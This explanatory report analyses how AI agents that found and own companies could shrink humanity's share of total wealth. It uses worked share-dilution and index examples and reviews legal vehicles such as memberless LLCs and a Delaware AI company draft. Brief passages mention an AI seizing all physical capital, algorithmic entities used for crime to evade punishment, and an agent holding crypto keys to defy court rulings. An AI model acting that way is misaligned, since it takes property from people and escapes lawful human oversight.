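# Dilution of human-held wealth by new capital that AI agents create and own

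## What does it mean for AI-created capital to dilute human wealth?

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. If such agents start companies and keep the value those companies build up, people will share the world's wealth with a new kind of owner. People could keep every house, share and savings account they have today, and see all of it rise in value, yet still own a shrinking fraction of the total. Investors call this dilution when it happens within a company, where issuing new shares to somebody else leaves an existing shareholder who has sold nothing with a smaller fraction of the company. The claim that AI could dilute human wealth as a whole is a forecast about an economy in which AI agents do most of the work and start many of the firms.

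### Wealth, capital and claims

Wealth, which national statistics call "net worth", is the value of what somebody owns minus what they owe. A family with a $400,000 house and a $300,000 mortgage has $100,000 of wealth. The things somebody owns are their assets. The UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of macroeconomic terms and definitions*, which supports the 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts, defines an asset as a store of value that brings its owner economic benefits over a period of time.

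Capital is the part of wealth that helps to produce something. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay written with Patel, the economist Trammell uses the word for everything productive besides labour, from a barber's chair and scissors to the equipment in a factory. Readers often take "capital" to mean money. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) opens by clarifying that capital also includes factories and data centres.

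A financial claim is an asset that exists because someone else owes its holder something. A bank deposit is a claim on the bank, and a bond is a claim on whoever borrowed the money. Equity, usually held as shares, is a claim on what remains of a company's value after the claims of its creditors. If a company's assets would sell for $10 million and it owes $4 million, its equity is worth $6 million, and a tenth of the shares is worth $600,000. A count of the world's wealth therefore has to include either a factory or the shares in the company that owns it, because including both would count the same value twice.

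The price of equity depends on the profits that buyers expect, so a firm's equity can be worth far more than its founders and backers spent. A start-up with twenty laptops can be worth a billion dollars. Nobody has to save that amount first for this wealth to exist, so who owns new firms is a separate question from who has savings.

### The amount people own and the share they own

Let H be the value of everything whose final owners are people, and A the value of everything that AI agents own. H includes what people hold through pension funds, companies and governments. The human share is then

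h = H / (H + A).

Suppose people initially own all wealth, worth 100 units, so H = 100, A = 0 and h = 1. Some years later, human wealth has doubled after inflation to 200, and AI agents have come to own firms and equipment worth another 200. Total wealth is now 400, so h = 200/400, or one half. The human share has halved even though people are twice as rich and nobody has lost anything.

The human share of wealth, h = H / (H + A), can also be written as 1 / (1 + A/H), so it depends only on the ratio of AI-owned wealth to human wealth. Once both sides own something, the human share falls whenever AI-owned wealth grows by a larger percentage than human wealth, even if human wealth is growing fast. If each side owns half, and human wealth then grows by 20% in a year while AI-owned wealth grows by 30%, the human share falls from 50% to 48%.

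The measure h does not depend on how human wealth is divided among people. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, but h would be the same if the same total were divided equally. Inequality among people and inequality between people and AIs could even move in opposite directions. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a scenario in which inequality among people rises for a while and then may decline again, as the human economy becomes a small and fairly stagnant part of a much larger one.

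### Three ways for the human share to fall

AI agents, or somebody acting through them, could take what people own by **seizure**. National accounts already have an entry for this, "uncompensated seizures", which covers assets taken without payment for reasons other than taxes, fines and the like. Human-held wealth (H) falls and AI-held wealth (A) rises by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. In one scenario from Growiec and colleagues, a sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights and captures all physical capital. Human incomes are then whatever the AI chooses to allow, possibly zero.

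**Saving.** AI agents that already own something could reinvest more of their income than people do. Suppose each side starts with 100 and earns 10% a year, and the AI owners reinvest all their income while people spend half of theirs. After ten years the AI owners have about 259 and people about 163, so the human share has fallen from 50% to 39% without any theft or difference in investing skill. The same arithmetic applies to the rich and poor people Trammell describes in a fully automated economy. In Trammell's account, income inequality would settle at a stable, very high level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. If some people persistently saved more, they would pull ever further ahead.

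**New capital.** An AI agent could start a firm and keep the equity. Take H = 100 and A = 0 again, and suppose an agent builds a company worth 50 with almost no outside money. H is still 100, A is now 50, and the human share has fallen to two thirds. This is dilution in the strict sense, which is the subject of this report. Unlike saving, it requires no prior AI wealth, and unlike seizure, it breaks no property law. In practice it would probably also add to AI wealth through saving, because the agent could reinvest its stake. The example is simplified, since a successful new firm may take customers from existing firms and so reduce H.

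Growiec and colleagues describe a scenario close to the peaceful version of this, which they call a dual human–TAI economy. TAI, or transformative AI, is their term for AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than people. In the dual economy, the AI respects human property, and people and AI both accumulate machines, computers and robots. AI owns only part of this physical capital at first, but they expect the human share to shrink toward zero over time.

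I would not lean hard on that last step.

That last step is more an expectation than a derivation. Their model specifies the technology in detail but, by design, leaves open people's preferences, including how much they save, and the relative growth of two fortunes depends on those preferences. The expectation also depends on the human side of their dual economy running on human work, perhaps with AI as a tool, while the AI side booms separately. If people instead owned shares in the data centres and robots that the fast-growing side uses, their capital would grow along with it, and the human share could level off well above zero.

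### Running an asset and owning it

Software already runs a great deal of property without changing the human share. Suppose an AI agent runs a data centre, where it sets the prices, orders the chips, schedules the repairs and approves the electricity contracts, while a pension fund holds all the equity. The earnings belong to the fund and, through it, to its members. The data centre is AI-managed capital, which an AI agent runs but whose returns belong to people or to firms that people own. AI-owned capital consists of assets whose returns an AI agent can keep and use for its own ends, with no person or human-owned firm entitled to them. Only AI-owned capital counts towards A.

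To tell which is which, one has to identify the beneficial owner, meaning whoever is finally entitled to an asset's returns, who may not be the owner named on the title deed. Law and statistics already use this idea. A trustee holds property in the trustee's own name for somebody else's benefit. When an airline leases an aircraft under a finance lease, the leasing company is the legal owner, but the UN Statistics Division treats the airline as the "economic owner" because it carries the risks and rewards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, decided in 2022 that authorities must have access to accurate information on the true owners of companies. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains how countries can collect this information, so that criminals and sanctions evaders cannot hide behind anonymous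 shell companies. An AI agent with its own shell company would pose the same tracing problem, except that the beneficial owner might not be a person.

There are cases near the border. *How to Count AIs*,

 a legal paper of 2026 on liability for AI agents, discusses "A-corps", corporations that AI runs and a human owns. A successful A-corp would accumulate resources, and by the definition above all of them are AI-managed, because the human owner can claim them. But as *How to Count AIs* points out, an owner whose A-corp performs well might find it rational to pay the AI a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals. While the owner can withdraw the permission, those assets still belong in H. Pay that the agent may keep, invest and pass on has crossed into A.

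For a single country, an AI owner looks much like a foreign one. Growiec and colleagues use the same term in their equations for both, since it makes no difference to the local population whether the gains from local machines go to foreigners or to autonomous AI. Adding up all countries returns foreign owners' wealth to H, because those owners are people, but it still leaves out what AI agents own.

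The human share also doesn't measure control. It could be 100% in an economy where every manager is software. People who own all the equity can still have little say in what companies do, for instance because their shares carry no votes. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control over capital each would give citizens, and it places cash payments from the state well below shares that citizens own themselves.

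### Where the claim comes from

In most discussions of a fully automated economy, people end up as rentiers of some kind, living off the returns on what they own without working. Trammell puts capital's share of national income in developed countries at 20% to 40% historically, with wages making up the rest, and expects it to rise towards 100% once labour no longer limits production. Anyone without capital would then need transfers. Under one current policy idea, universal basic capital, the government would give people assets such as shares in an index fund, so that they could live off the dividends.

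Some writers expect the division of wealth in such a world to freeze. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, summarises that essay's argument that AI will take over all labour, including founding businesses, and give everyone roughly equally good investment advice, so everyone's existing capital will grow at the same rate. In this scenario the only owners are people who were already there, so A is fixed at zero and the human share stays at 100% however fast the economy grows.

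The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a May 2024 essay against the idea that people could remain in charge as rentiers. Millidge concluded that even if people own all capital at first and everything stays peaceful and lawful, their share of capital will shrink rapidly unless they capture all of the value that new growth creates. On this view, people may live far better than they do now, but economic power will pass to AI systems.

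Much of the disagreement is over whether the agent that founds a company has an owner. Trammell expects new fortunes to stop displacing old ones when entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". If such an agent builds a company worth a billion dollars, the billion goes to whoever owns the agent, and H rises. The UN Statistics Division also currently treats AI as something owned, listing it among intellectual property products alongside film originals and mineral exploration. Millidge's forecast concerns independent agents, which can hold the billion themselves.

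## How can new shares and new firms shrink a holder's slice when nothing is taken?

If an existing company issues new shares to an AI agent that can own property in its own right, people's fraction of that company can fall while their fraction of all wealth stays the same. If the agent instead founds a company and keeps part of it, people's fraction of all wealth can fall even though they still fully own the companies they had before.

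### One share issue at three prices

Suppose people own all 100 shares of a firm worth 100, so each share is worth 1. The firm then issues 25 new shares to an AI agent. People now hold 100 of the 125 shares, or 80% of the firm, regardless of what the agent paid.

The price the agent pays for the 25 new shares affects what people's 100 shares are worth. If the agent pays the fair price of 1 per share, the firm receives 25 in cash and is worth 125, so each share is still worth 1 and people's stake is still worth 100. If the agent pays half price, the firm receives 12.5 and is worth 112.5, so each share is worth 0.90 and people's stake falls to 90. If the firm gives the shares away, it is still worth 100, so each share is worth 0.80 and people's stake falls to 80.

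The table also shows the effect on total wealth, assuming that people own only the firm and the agent starts with 100 in cash, so people start with 50% of all wealth.

| | Firm's value | Value per share | Human stake | Human fraction of the firm | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the issue | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Fair price (agent pays 25) | 125 | 1.00 | 100 | 80% | 50% |
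| Half price (agent pays 12.5) | 112.5 | 0.90 | 90 | 80% | 45% |
| Free | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 80% | 40% |

When a firm issues new shares to an agent at the fair price, people own a smaller fraction of the firm but the same fraction of all wealth, because the agent has only swapped cash for shares of equal value. If the agent gets the shares below the fair price or for free, both fractions fall. People still hold the same 100 shares, but 10 or 20 of their value has passed to the agent.

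In practice, nobody can be sure what the fair price is. Suppose the agent has worked out that the firm is worth 200, while the shareholders believe it is worth 100. The agent pays 25 for new shares, which looks fair to them, and gets a fifth of a firm now worth 225. That stake is worth 45, so the agent has gained 20 at the shareholders' expense.

### Shares given as pay

Companies often give staff shares in return for work. *Accounting for Share-Based Payments*, a paper on the stock-option rule that US accounting standard-setters adopted in December 2004, argues that the existing shareholders bear the cost of such pay, because the company gives up no asset. The paper cites a US judge who wrote in 2005 that after a share issue "there are just more (and smaller) slices" of the same pie.

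Whether the old shareholders end up poorer depends on how much value the agent's work adds. Suppose the agent in the example gets its 25 shares as pay, and its work raises the firm's value by W. People then hold 80% of 100 + W. They break even if W is 25, since 80% of 125 is 100. If W is 50, their stake is worth 120, which is 20 more than before.

The accounting paper works through a similar case over three years. The owners put in $100 for ten shares, and in the first year the staff receive ten new shares for work worth $100. The combined $200 earns 10%, so the firm ends the year worth $220, or $11 a share. The owners have given up half the firm and made 10% on their money. In each of the next two years, the staff do another $100 of work for new shares at the current price, and the firm again earns 10%. After three years the firm is worth $497 and has about 37.4 shares. The owners' ten shares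 are 27% of the firm and are worth about $133, the same as $100 invested at 10% for three years.

If the staff were AI agents that kept their shares, the owners' share of the firm would have fallen from 100% to about 25%, even though they earned the full return on their capital. It falls this fast because each year's work in the example is worth as much as the owners' whole original investment.

Paying an agent in shares therefore complicates the lesson from the table. An agent that buys shares with cash gives up an asset it already owned, so the human share of all wealth doesn't change. An agent that earns shares by working gives up nothing that counted as wealth. Even at the break-even point, where people have lost nothing, the agent owns 25 more than before, so the human share falls. A cash wage of 25 that the agent saved would have had the same effect.

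### Founding a firm

Suppose people own all wealth, worth 100, and an AI agent founds a firm. Human investors put in 10 for 20% of the shares. The firm is then worth 50, so the investors' stake is worth the 10 they paid and the agent's stake is worth 40. People still have 100, made up of 90 in old assets and 10 in the new firm, but total wealth is now 140, so their share has fallen from 100% to about 71%.

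The 40 is the founder's surplus, the amount a new firm is worth beyond the money and other inputs that outsiders put into it. The founder keeps all of it here because the investors paid a price that already reflected the firm's full value. If the investors had received half the shares for the same 10, they and the founder would each hold 25. Human wealth would then be 115 and the human share 82%.

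Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018), in *Left Behind*, put this split into a model of the whole economy. An inventor with an idea for a new project bargains with a firm over the project's net value, which is the present value of its future profits minus the cost of the equipment it needs. "Inventor" here covers skilled staff, founders, early backers and executives. The inventor gets a fraction η of the net value and the firm's shareholders get the rest. With the 20% stake above, η is 1. With the 50% stake, the founder keeps 25 of the 40, so η is about 0.63. In the model, shareholders miss part of the gain from innovation even when they own the firms that innovate.

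A new firm can also make old ones less valuable by taking their customers or profits, which is called displacement. If the agent's firm reduces the value of human-owned companies by 20, human wealth falls to 80, the founder still has 40, and the human share is 80/120, or about 67%. The owners of the old companies have kept all their shares and had no right to their customers' loyalty, so nobody has legally taken anything from them. But total wealth has risen by only 20, so the other half of the founder's 40 is a transfer from those owners.

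Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, describe how innovation reduces both the profits of existing firms and the value of older workers' skills. The human share of wealth does not include the loss in the value of skills, because skills are not assets that anyone can sell. That loss would reduce the share only later, if people on lower wages saved less.

How much of a newcomer's value comes from others depends on how closely its products compete with theirs. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2025) models firms that earn profits from "blueprints", or designs for new products. As the number of blueprints, N, grows, total output rises in proportion to N^(1−α) and the profit on each blueprint falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the number of blueprints rises by 10%, total profits rise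 by about 4.9%, while profits on the old blueprints fall by about 4.7%. The new blueprints earn about 9.5% of the original total, and nearly half of that comes from the old ones. With a higher α, a larger share of the new blueprints' profits would come from the old ones, and total output would grow less.

Some old assets gain value when new firms arrive. Gârleanu and Panageas note that old and new firms alike use real estate and commodities, so owners of these assets are safe from this kind of displacement. Kogan and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of invention. Some work only in new equipment, which competes with older equipment, while others make labour more productive everywhere and so raise the output of existing capital too. If the agent's firm had displaced nothing and raised the value of human-owned land by 20, human wealth would be 120 and the human share 75%. With a founder's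 stake of 40, no plausible gain on old assets would return the human share to its original 100%.

### Buying the founder out

People could try to reverse the dilution by buying the agent's shares. In the version without displacement, they pay 40 in cash for a stake worth 40. Human wealth is still 100 and the agent still has 40, so the human share is still 71%. People now own the whole company and can run it as they like, but the agent can use the cash to found another. The human share would recover only if the agent spent the money without getting an asset in return, for instance on electricity to run itself.

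Buying earlier is of limited help, because investors pay for the surplus they expect to receive. In the model of Gârleanu and Panageas, funds can buy a fraction υ (upsilon) of each new firm before anyone knows which ones will succeed. The founders must keep the remaining 1 − υ so that they still have a reason to work hard. Suppose ten agents are about to found firms, one of which will produce a surplus of 40 and the rest nothing. Before the outcome is known, the surplus from each firm is worth 4 on average. Investors buy half of each claim for 2, paying 20 in all, and end up with half of the winner's surplus, also worth 20. The agents as a group then have 20 in cash and 20 in shares, the same total of 40 they would have had if nobody had bought anything.

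Buying early at a fair price spreads the gains and losses from luck among more people, but the surplus still goes to the founders. Investors gain on average only if the founders sell for less than their prospects are worth, perhaps because they dislike risk or have no other source of money. The outcome depends on who is entitled to the surplus when the firm is founded. If a person owns the agent, the whole 40 is human wealth from the first day and there is nothing to buy back.

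Most people also can't buy many of the claims that would matter. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models households that can buy listed AI shares but not founders' stakes or shares in companies that are still unlisted or don't exist yet. AI agents wrote the paper, apart from a preface by Chen. In its main example, a sudden jump in AI productivity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the households' share of it, so they consume 25% less than before. Knowing this could happen, the households buy listed AI shares as partial insurance. This insurance is expensive. If the chance of a jump is 1% a period, the price of those shares relative to their dividends is roughly double that of other shares. Chen assumes the size of the households' loss, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how large it is.

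### Owning the whole market

An index fund, which holds a little of every company in a stock index, does not prevent dilution. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) explains why someone who owns 1% of everything today will not keep owning 1% as the economy changes.

Their model divides time into periods, with new firms appearing in each. Y_t is the total output of all firms in period t, and u_t, a random number that is never negative, is the strength of displacement in that period. New firms produce a fraction 1 − e^(−u_t) of total output and older firms produce the remaining e^(−u_t), where e is about 2.718. If u_t is 0, new firms produce nothing of value. If it is 0.02, they produce about 2% of the total, and if it is 0.7, about half. Because the form is exponential, the values of u add up across periods. A firm that goes through u = 0.02 and then u = 0.03 keeps e^(−0.05),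 or about 95%, of its original fraction of output.

For the firms that existed a period ago, it follows that

growth of their dividends = growth of all dividends − u,

with growth measured in logarithms, which for small changes are close to percentages. If all dividends grow by 5% and u is 2%, the owners of the existing firms see their dividends grow by 3%. They get richer and their fraction of the total falls.

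The same gap appears in stock indices. The companies in a large index are worth trillions in total, so the index provider divides that value by a number called the divisor to get a manageable level such as 2,000. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology* explains that adding a company should not make the index jump, because holders of the existing companies have not become richer. The provider therefore raises the divisor to offset the new company's value. The divisor works like a count of notional shares in the whole market, and it rises when new firms are added, just as a company's share count rises when it issues shares.

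Say the companies in an index are worth 1,000 and the divisor is 10, so the index stands at 100. New companies worth 250 join. The total is now 1,250, and the provider sets the divisor to 12.5 to keep the index at 100. The newcomers make up 250/1,250, or 20%, of the enlarged market. In the model's terms, e^(−u) is 0.8 and u is 0.223. The logarithm of the divisor has risen by log(12.5/10), which is also 0.223. Gârleanu and colleagues show that this holds in general:

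log S_(t+1) − log S_t = u_(t+1),

where S_t is the divisor in period t. The rise in the divisor measures displacement exactly only if every new firm joins the market as soon as it exists and nothing else changes the number of shares. Real firms list years after their founding, and existing companies issue shares and buy them back, so researchers have to separate these effects before they can estimate u from real indices.

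An investor who owned 1% of the old market had shares worth 10. Buying 1% of the new companies costs another 2.5. The investor can pay for this from savings, or can sell a fifth of the old shares and buy 2 worth of the new ones, which leaves 10 out of 1,250, or 0.8% of the whole market. An index fund that receives no new money makes the same trade automatically, so it always holds shares in every company, but its fraction of the market shrinks as new companies are added.

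Nasdaq announced on December 3, 2026 that the AI company Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 index on December 21, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Funds that track the index will then have to own the stock, and JPMorgan estimates that they will need to buy about $12.7 billion of it, according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Anthropic had sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, raising about $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). The shares closed at $121.04 on the day of Nasdaq's announcement. A fund that buys at around that price gets shares worth what it paid, but no part of the value the company built up earlier. The human share of wealth does not change, because that earlier value belongs to founders, staff and backers who are people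 or firms that people own. If the founders had been AI agents, the human share would already have fallen, and the funds' purchases would not raise it again.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2024), the essay that forecasts a shrinking human share, also points out that an index fund holds only part of the economy. Most of the growth in an economic upheaval goes to new entrants, and no fund can buy a piece of every start-up. Some of the best start-ups hardly need outside money. Millidge cites early industrialists who borrowed enough to buy one factory or mine and paid for the rest out of profits. By the time outsiders can buy into such a firm, its existing owners already hold most of its value.

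The 2015 model deliberately leaves out wages and physical capital, and it assigns new firms by lottery. Each household receives one firm, nearly all of the firms are worthless, and nobody can sell a claim in advance on the firm they might receive. Gârleanu and colleagues argue that letting households invest in existing firms' equipment would not protect them, as long as firms have some market power or their returns diminish as they grow. The paper also counts the shares that existing companies issue to pay executives as a form of displacement, because those shares send profits to a small group. That definition seems too broad for judging who gains and loses, because it ignores whatever the executives' work was worth to the other shareholders.

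In the lottery, if a household wins nothing, its fraction of total consumption is multiplied by e^(−u) every period. Humanity as a whole keeps 100% because the winners are also people. If AI agents received all the valuable new firms instead, every household's fraction would be multiplied by e^(−u). With a u of 0.02, the human share would fall from 100% to about 98% in one period.

The argument that the division of wealth will freeze, which Astral Codex Ten summarised, has a gap. Equal returns keep existing owners' wealth in the same proportions, but all of them can still lose share to the owners of new capital. The human share freezes only if the existing owners also own the new firms from the start.

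### Inventions, tokens and debt

An agent could also create a loan, a patent, a program or a digital token. One test of whether any of these adds to the world's wealth is whether somebody else owes what the holder owns. In the draft United Nations standard for national accounts, every financial claim, including company shares, has a matching liability. A new claim that isn't backed by anything new therefore adds equally to the holder's assets and the issuer's liabilities, so total wealth stays the same.

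If a person lends an agent 10, neither side's wealth changes, because the person has swapped 10 in cash for a claim worth 10, and the agent has 10 in cash but owes 10. If the agent uses the loan to build the same firm worth 50, it owns 40 after subtracting the debt, and the human share is 71%, exactly as when it sold a fifth of the shares. The results differ if the firm then doubles in value to 100. An investor with a fifth of the shares has 20, while the lender still has 10. The human share is 58% with the share sale and 53% with the loan, because a loan leaves all of the unexpected gain with the agent. The loan itself shifts wealth if the agent fails to repay and keeps what it bought with the money, or if the interest rate was unfair from the start.

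**Inventions and software.** A new industrial process can be valuable without anyone owing anything. If an agent invents one with a net value of 40, sells it to a human-owned firm and splits the gain equally with it, people's wealth rises from 100 to 120 and the agent's from 0 to 20. The human share is then 86%. If the agent publishes the invention for anyone to use, the agent owns nothing. Customers benefit from lower prices, or firms earn more by using the process, and any increase in the value of human-owned firms adds to human wealth.

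Some digital tokens are claims on an issuer, and others have no liability behind them. In *The recording of crypto assets in macroeconomic statistics*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tells statisticians to treat the first kind as debt, equity or a derivative. Tokens of the second kind that are meant to serve as money go into a separate category of assets that are neither financial nor produced. According to an IMF article reposted by EACCNY, a New York business association, these tokens count towards national wealth, but creating them does not count towards gross domestic product.

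By this standard, an agent that creates a token and keeps units with a market value of 40 has added 40 to its own wealth, and the human share is again 71%. The economy has no more machines, buildings or know-how than before, and the 40 lasts only as long as buyers believe in the token. Suppose people pay the agent 10 in cash for some units and the price then falls to zero. Total wealth is back at 100, but people now have 90 and the agent has 10. A new claim or token like this can shift wealth permanently even if the wealth it seemed to create disappears.

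### The leakage rate

Founders' stakes, shares given as pay and saved earnings all shift part of the economy's growth from people to AI agents. The leakage rate, λ (the Greek letter lambda), measures their combined effect as the fraction of the growth on human-held capital that AI agents end up owning. If human-held capital H produces growth at a rate g over a year, people keep (1 − λ) × g × H of that growth and agents get λ × g × H. Growth here includes the value of new firms that agents build with human money and machines, minus any value that old firms lose.

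If H is 100, growth is 20% and λ is 10%, people have 118 at the end of the year and agents have 2, so the human share is 98.3%. λ could be 10%, for example, if a quarter of the growth were founder's surplus in firms that agents start, and agents kept 40% of that surplus while people got the rest through their stakes. Displacement raises λ. If agents still gain 2 but old firms lose 4, net growth is 16 and λ is 12.5%. When people own every agent, all the growth goes to people and λ is zero, however many firms the agents start.

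The leakage rate leaves out what agents earn on capital they already own. Agents keep those earnings in any case, which further reduces the human share in later years.

Displacement in the 2015 model, u, measures the newcomers' share of the whole market, while λ measures the agents' share of growth alone. The newcomers counted in u can also have human owners. Even if agents own every new firm, u and λ can differ widely. Suppose humans own all capital at the start of a year, total wealth grows from 100 to 105, and agents end the year with 2% of it. They hold 2.1 out of growth of 5, so λ is 42%. If wealth had grown to 120 instead, their 2% would be 2.4 out of growth of 20, and λ would be 12%.

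In Millidge's illustration, existing owners "leak" 1% of value to AI newcomers in each round, so their share keeps shrinking geometrically. The illustration doesn't specify whether this is 1% of the growth, which would make λ 1%, or 1% of all capital, which would make λ 21% in an economy that grows by 5% a round.

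## Can an AI agent found a company and own what it earns today?

AI agents can already do much of the work of starting and running a company, but no agent has been confirmed to own the company it runs. US law treats an agent as software, which cannot own anything. An agent could own capital only through a legal entity with no human owner. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how to set one up under ordinary company law, though other lawyers doubt that courts would uphold it. Delaware is considering a new kind of company for AI agents to run, but under the draft law the profits would go to a person or another company.

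### Why an agent needs a legal entity

The owner of a house must be able to be named on the deed, sue a trespasser and be held liable for unpaid taxes. The law reserves these abilities for legal persons, meaning humans and certain organisations, such as companies. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) uses a deliberately narrow concept of legal personhood that covers basic legal acts such as making contracts, owning property, suing and holding shares. It does not include constitutional rights or depend on whether the owner has a mind.

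An agent without legal personhood can still bring in money, for instance by writing software for clients. But the clients' contracts are with the person who operates the agent, and that person receives the payments and owes the tax.

The same problem arises with what an agent creates. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. The court reasoned in part that the law gives a new copyright to the author, and a machine cannot own property.

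The legal entity usually proposed is the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. US states let the people who write that contract decide most of its terms. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that this flexibility is enough to give software legal personhood, or something very close to it.

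Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that agents could be used to raise money or buy companies, according to Government Technology. But she thought an agent probably could not start an LLC on its own, because the state's rules include various "human touches." This matters less if a person is willing to sign the forms and then step aside.

### A company with no members

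Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a company that software would run without any human owner. The 2019 essay on autonomous entities sets out the procedure:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The person transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
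4. The person withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

If the software then rents a warehouse, the LLC is the tenant. The software can be simple. One of Bayern's examples is an algorithm that holds money for the two sides of a deal. But the software would still need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose it by default.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the fourth step. He argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because that would defeat the purpose of the LLC statutes even if their wording seemed to allow it. Some statutes also limit how long an LLC can go without a member. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. New York's default period is 180 days. A memberless LLC could last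 longer only if its operating agreement could override the limit.

Bayern replies that the fourth step is not essential. The founder could set up two LLCs, A and B, both under the software's control, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company would still have a member, so no rule about memberless companies would apply, even though no person would remain in either. Corporations cannot normally vote shares they hold in themselves through a loop like this, but the typical LLC statute has no such ban.

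People could also remain members of the company but have almost no power. An operating agreement could let the software run the company unless a large majority of members voted to stop it, and that majority might be practically impossible to assemble. Bayern quotes Scherer as seeing nothing in the statutes that would obviously prevent such arrangements. One state that allowed them could be enough, because other states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

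Bayern makes a good case that a state office would accept the paperwork. It is harder to predict what a judge would do if a creditor or the founder's heirs claimed the company's money.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that an algorithm can control an LLC and treats this as a serious danger. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where it helps most to have no human controller who can be punished. They could also move quickly to whichever state or country had the weakest rules. LoPucki adds that governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. If so, an official count of AI-owned companies could miss those whose ownership is concealed.

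Even a memberless LLC would not necessarily hold AI-owned capital. Under the uniform act, a founder who withdraws as a member of an LLC worth $10 million loses the right to help run it but normally keeps the right to any profits it pays out. The $10 million would become AI-owned only if the founder also gave up that right and the operating agreement let the software use the money for its own purposes. If the agreement instead required the software to pay all profits to a hospital, the hospital would be the beneficial owner.

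Software could also lose its owner by accident. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails its subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the newsletter would keep running. The economist Tyler Cowen considers an agent that creates other agents nobody asked for, and suggests that no one owns them.

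Fagan would use old property rules to find such software an owner. Software running on a server that only one person or firm used would belong to that user. Software on a rented cloud server would go to whoever first gained decrypted access and took custody of it. The government could pay a bounty for capturing software that was not otherwise worth the trouble. These rules would return ownerless capital to human ownership, but a well-secured agent might be able to prevent anyone from gaining access. If it alone held the key to a cryptocurrency account, it could keep spending the money whatever a court decided about ownership.

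### State laws against AI personhood

At least three US states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

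These laws confirm that an agent cannot hold property in its own name, but they do not clearly block Bayern's method. An LLC is itself a legal person, so a state can deny personhood to the software and still recognise the company that carries out the software's decisions. A judge in one of these states might reject this arrangement on the grounds that the company was only a way around the ban, but the bans contain no explicit rule to that effect.

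Ohio's House Bill 469 is much broader. As introduced in September 2025, it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Assets associated with an AI system would belong to the people or organisations responsible for it. Such a law would stop software from running an LLC under Bayern's method, at least openly. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends in December 2026.

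### Who owns a Delaware AIC?

A draft bill of June 2, 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. Many businesses would probably take notice, since nearly 2.3 million have registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

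The AIC would own its property and could sue in its own name. The agent would run the business, and a single member would have the right to the profits. That member must be a living human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only as a manager, so the agent cannot be the member.

Suppose a Delaware company owned by people puts $2 million into a new AIC, and the agent builds a business worth $50 million. The founder's surplus is $48 million, and all of it belongs to the Delaware company, which is the AIC's member. The human share of wealth stays at 100% because the agent manages the AIC's capital but doesn't own it.

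The member could also change the agent's abilities and training, take profits out, or close the AIC and receive whatever remained after its debts. The draft rules out a memberless AIC, because an AIC that lost its member would have to dissolve, and its operating agreement could not change that rule.

It is less clear whether a member could give up its own rights. The draft lists rules that an operating agreement may not change, but the list does not include the member's right to close the AIC at any time or its right to take profits out while the company is running. A member could apparently sign away both rights and let the agent reinvest everything for decades. The capital would still be AI-managed, because the list does include the rule that gives the member the remaining assets when the AIC closes. But a right to money that may never arrive is not worth much, so the capital would be close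 to AI-owned.

### Could an intermediate company defeat the rule?

The draft also bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC. Without that ban, one agent's company could own a second agent's company, which could own a third, and so on.

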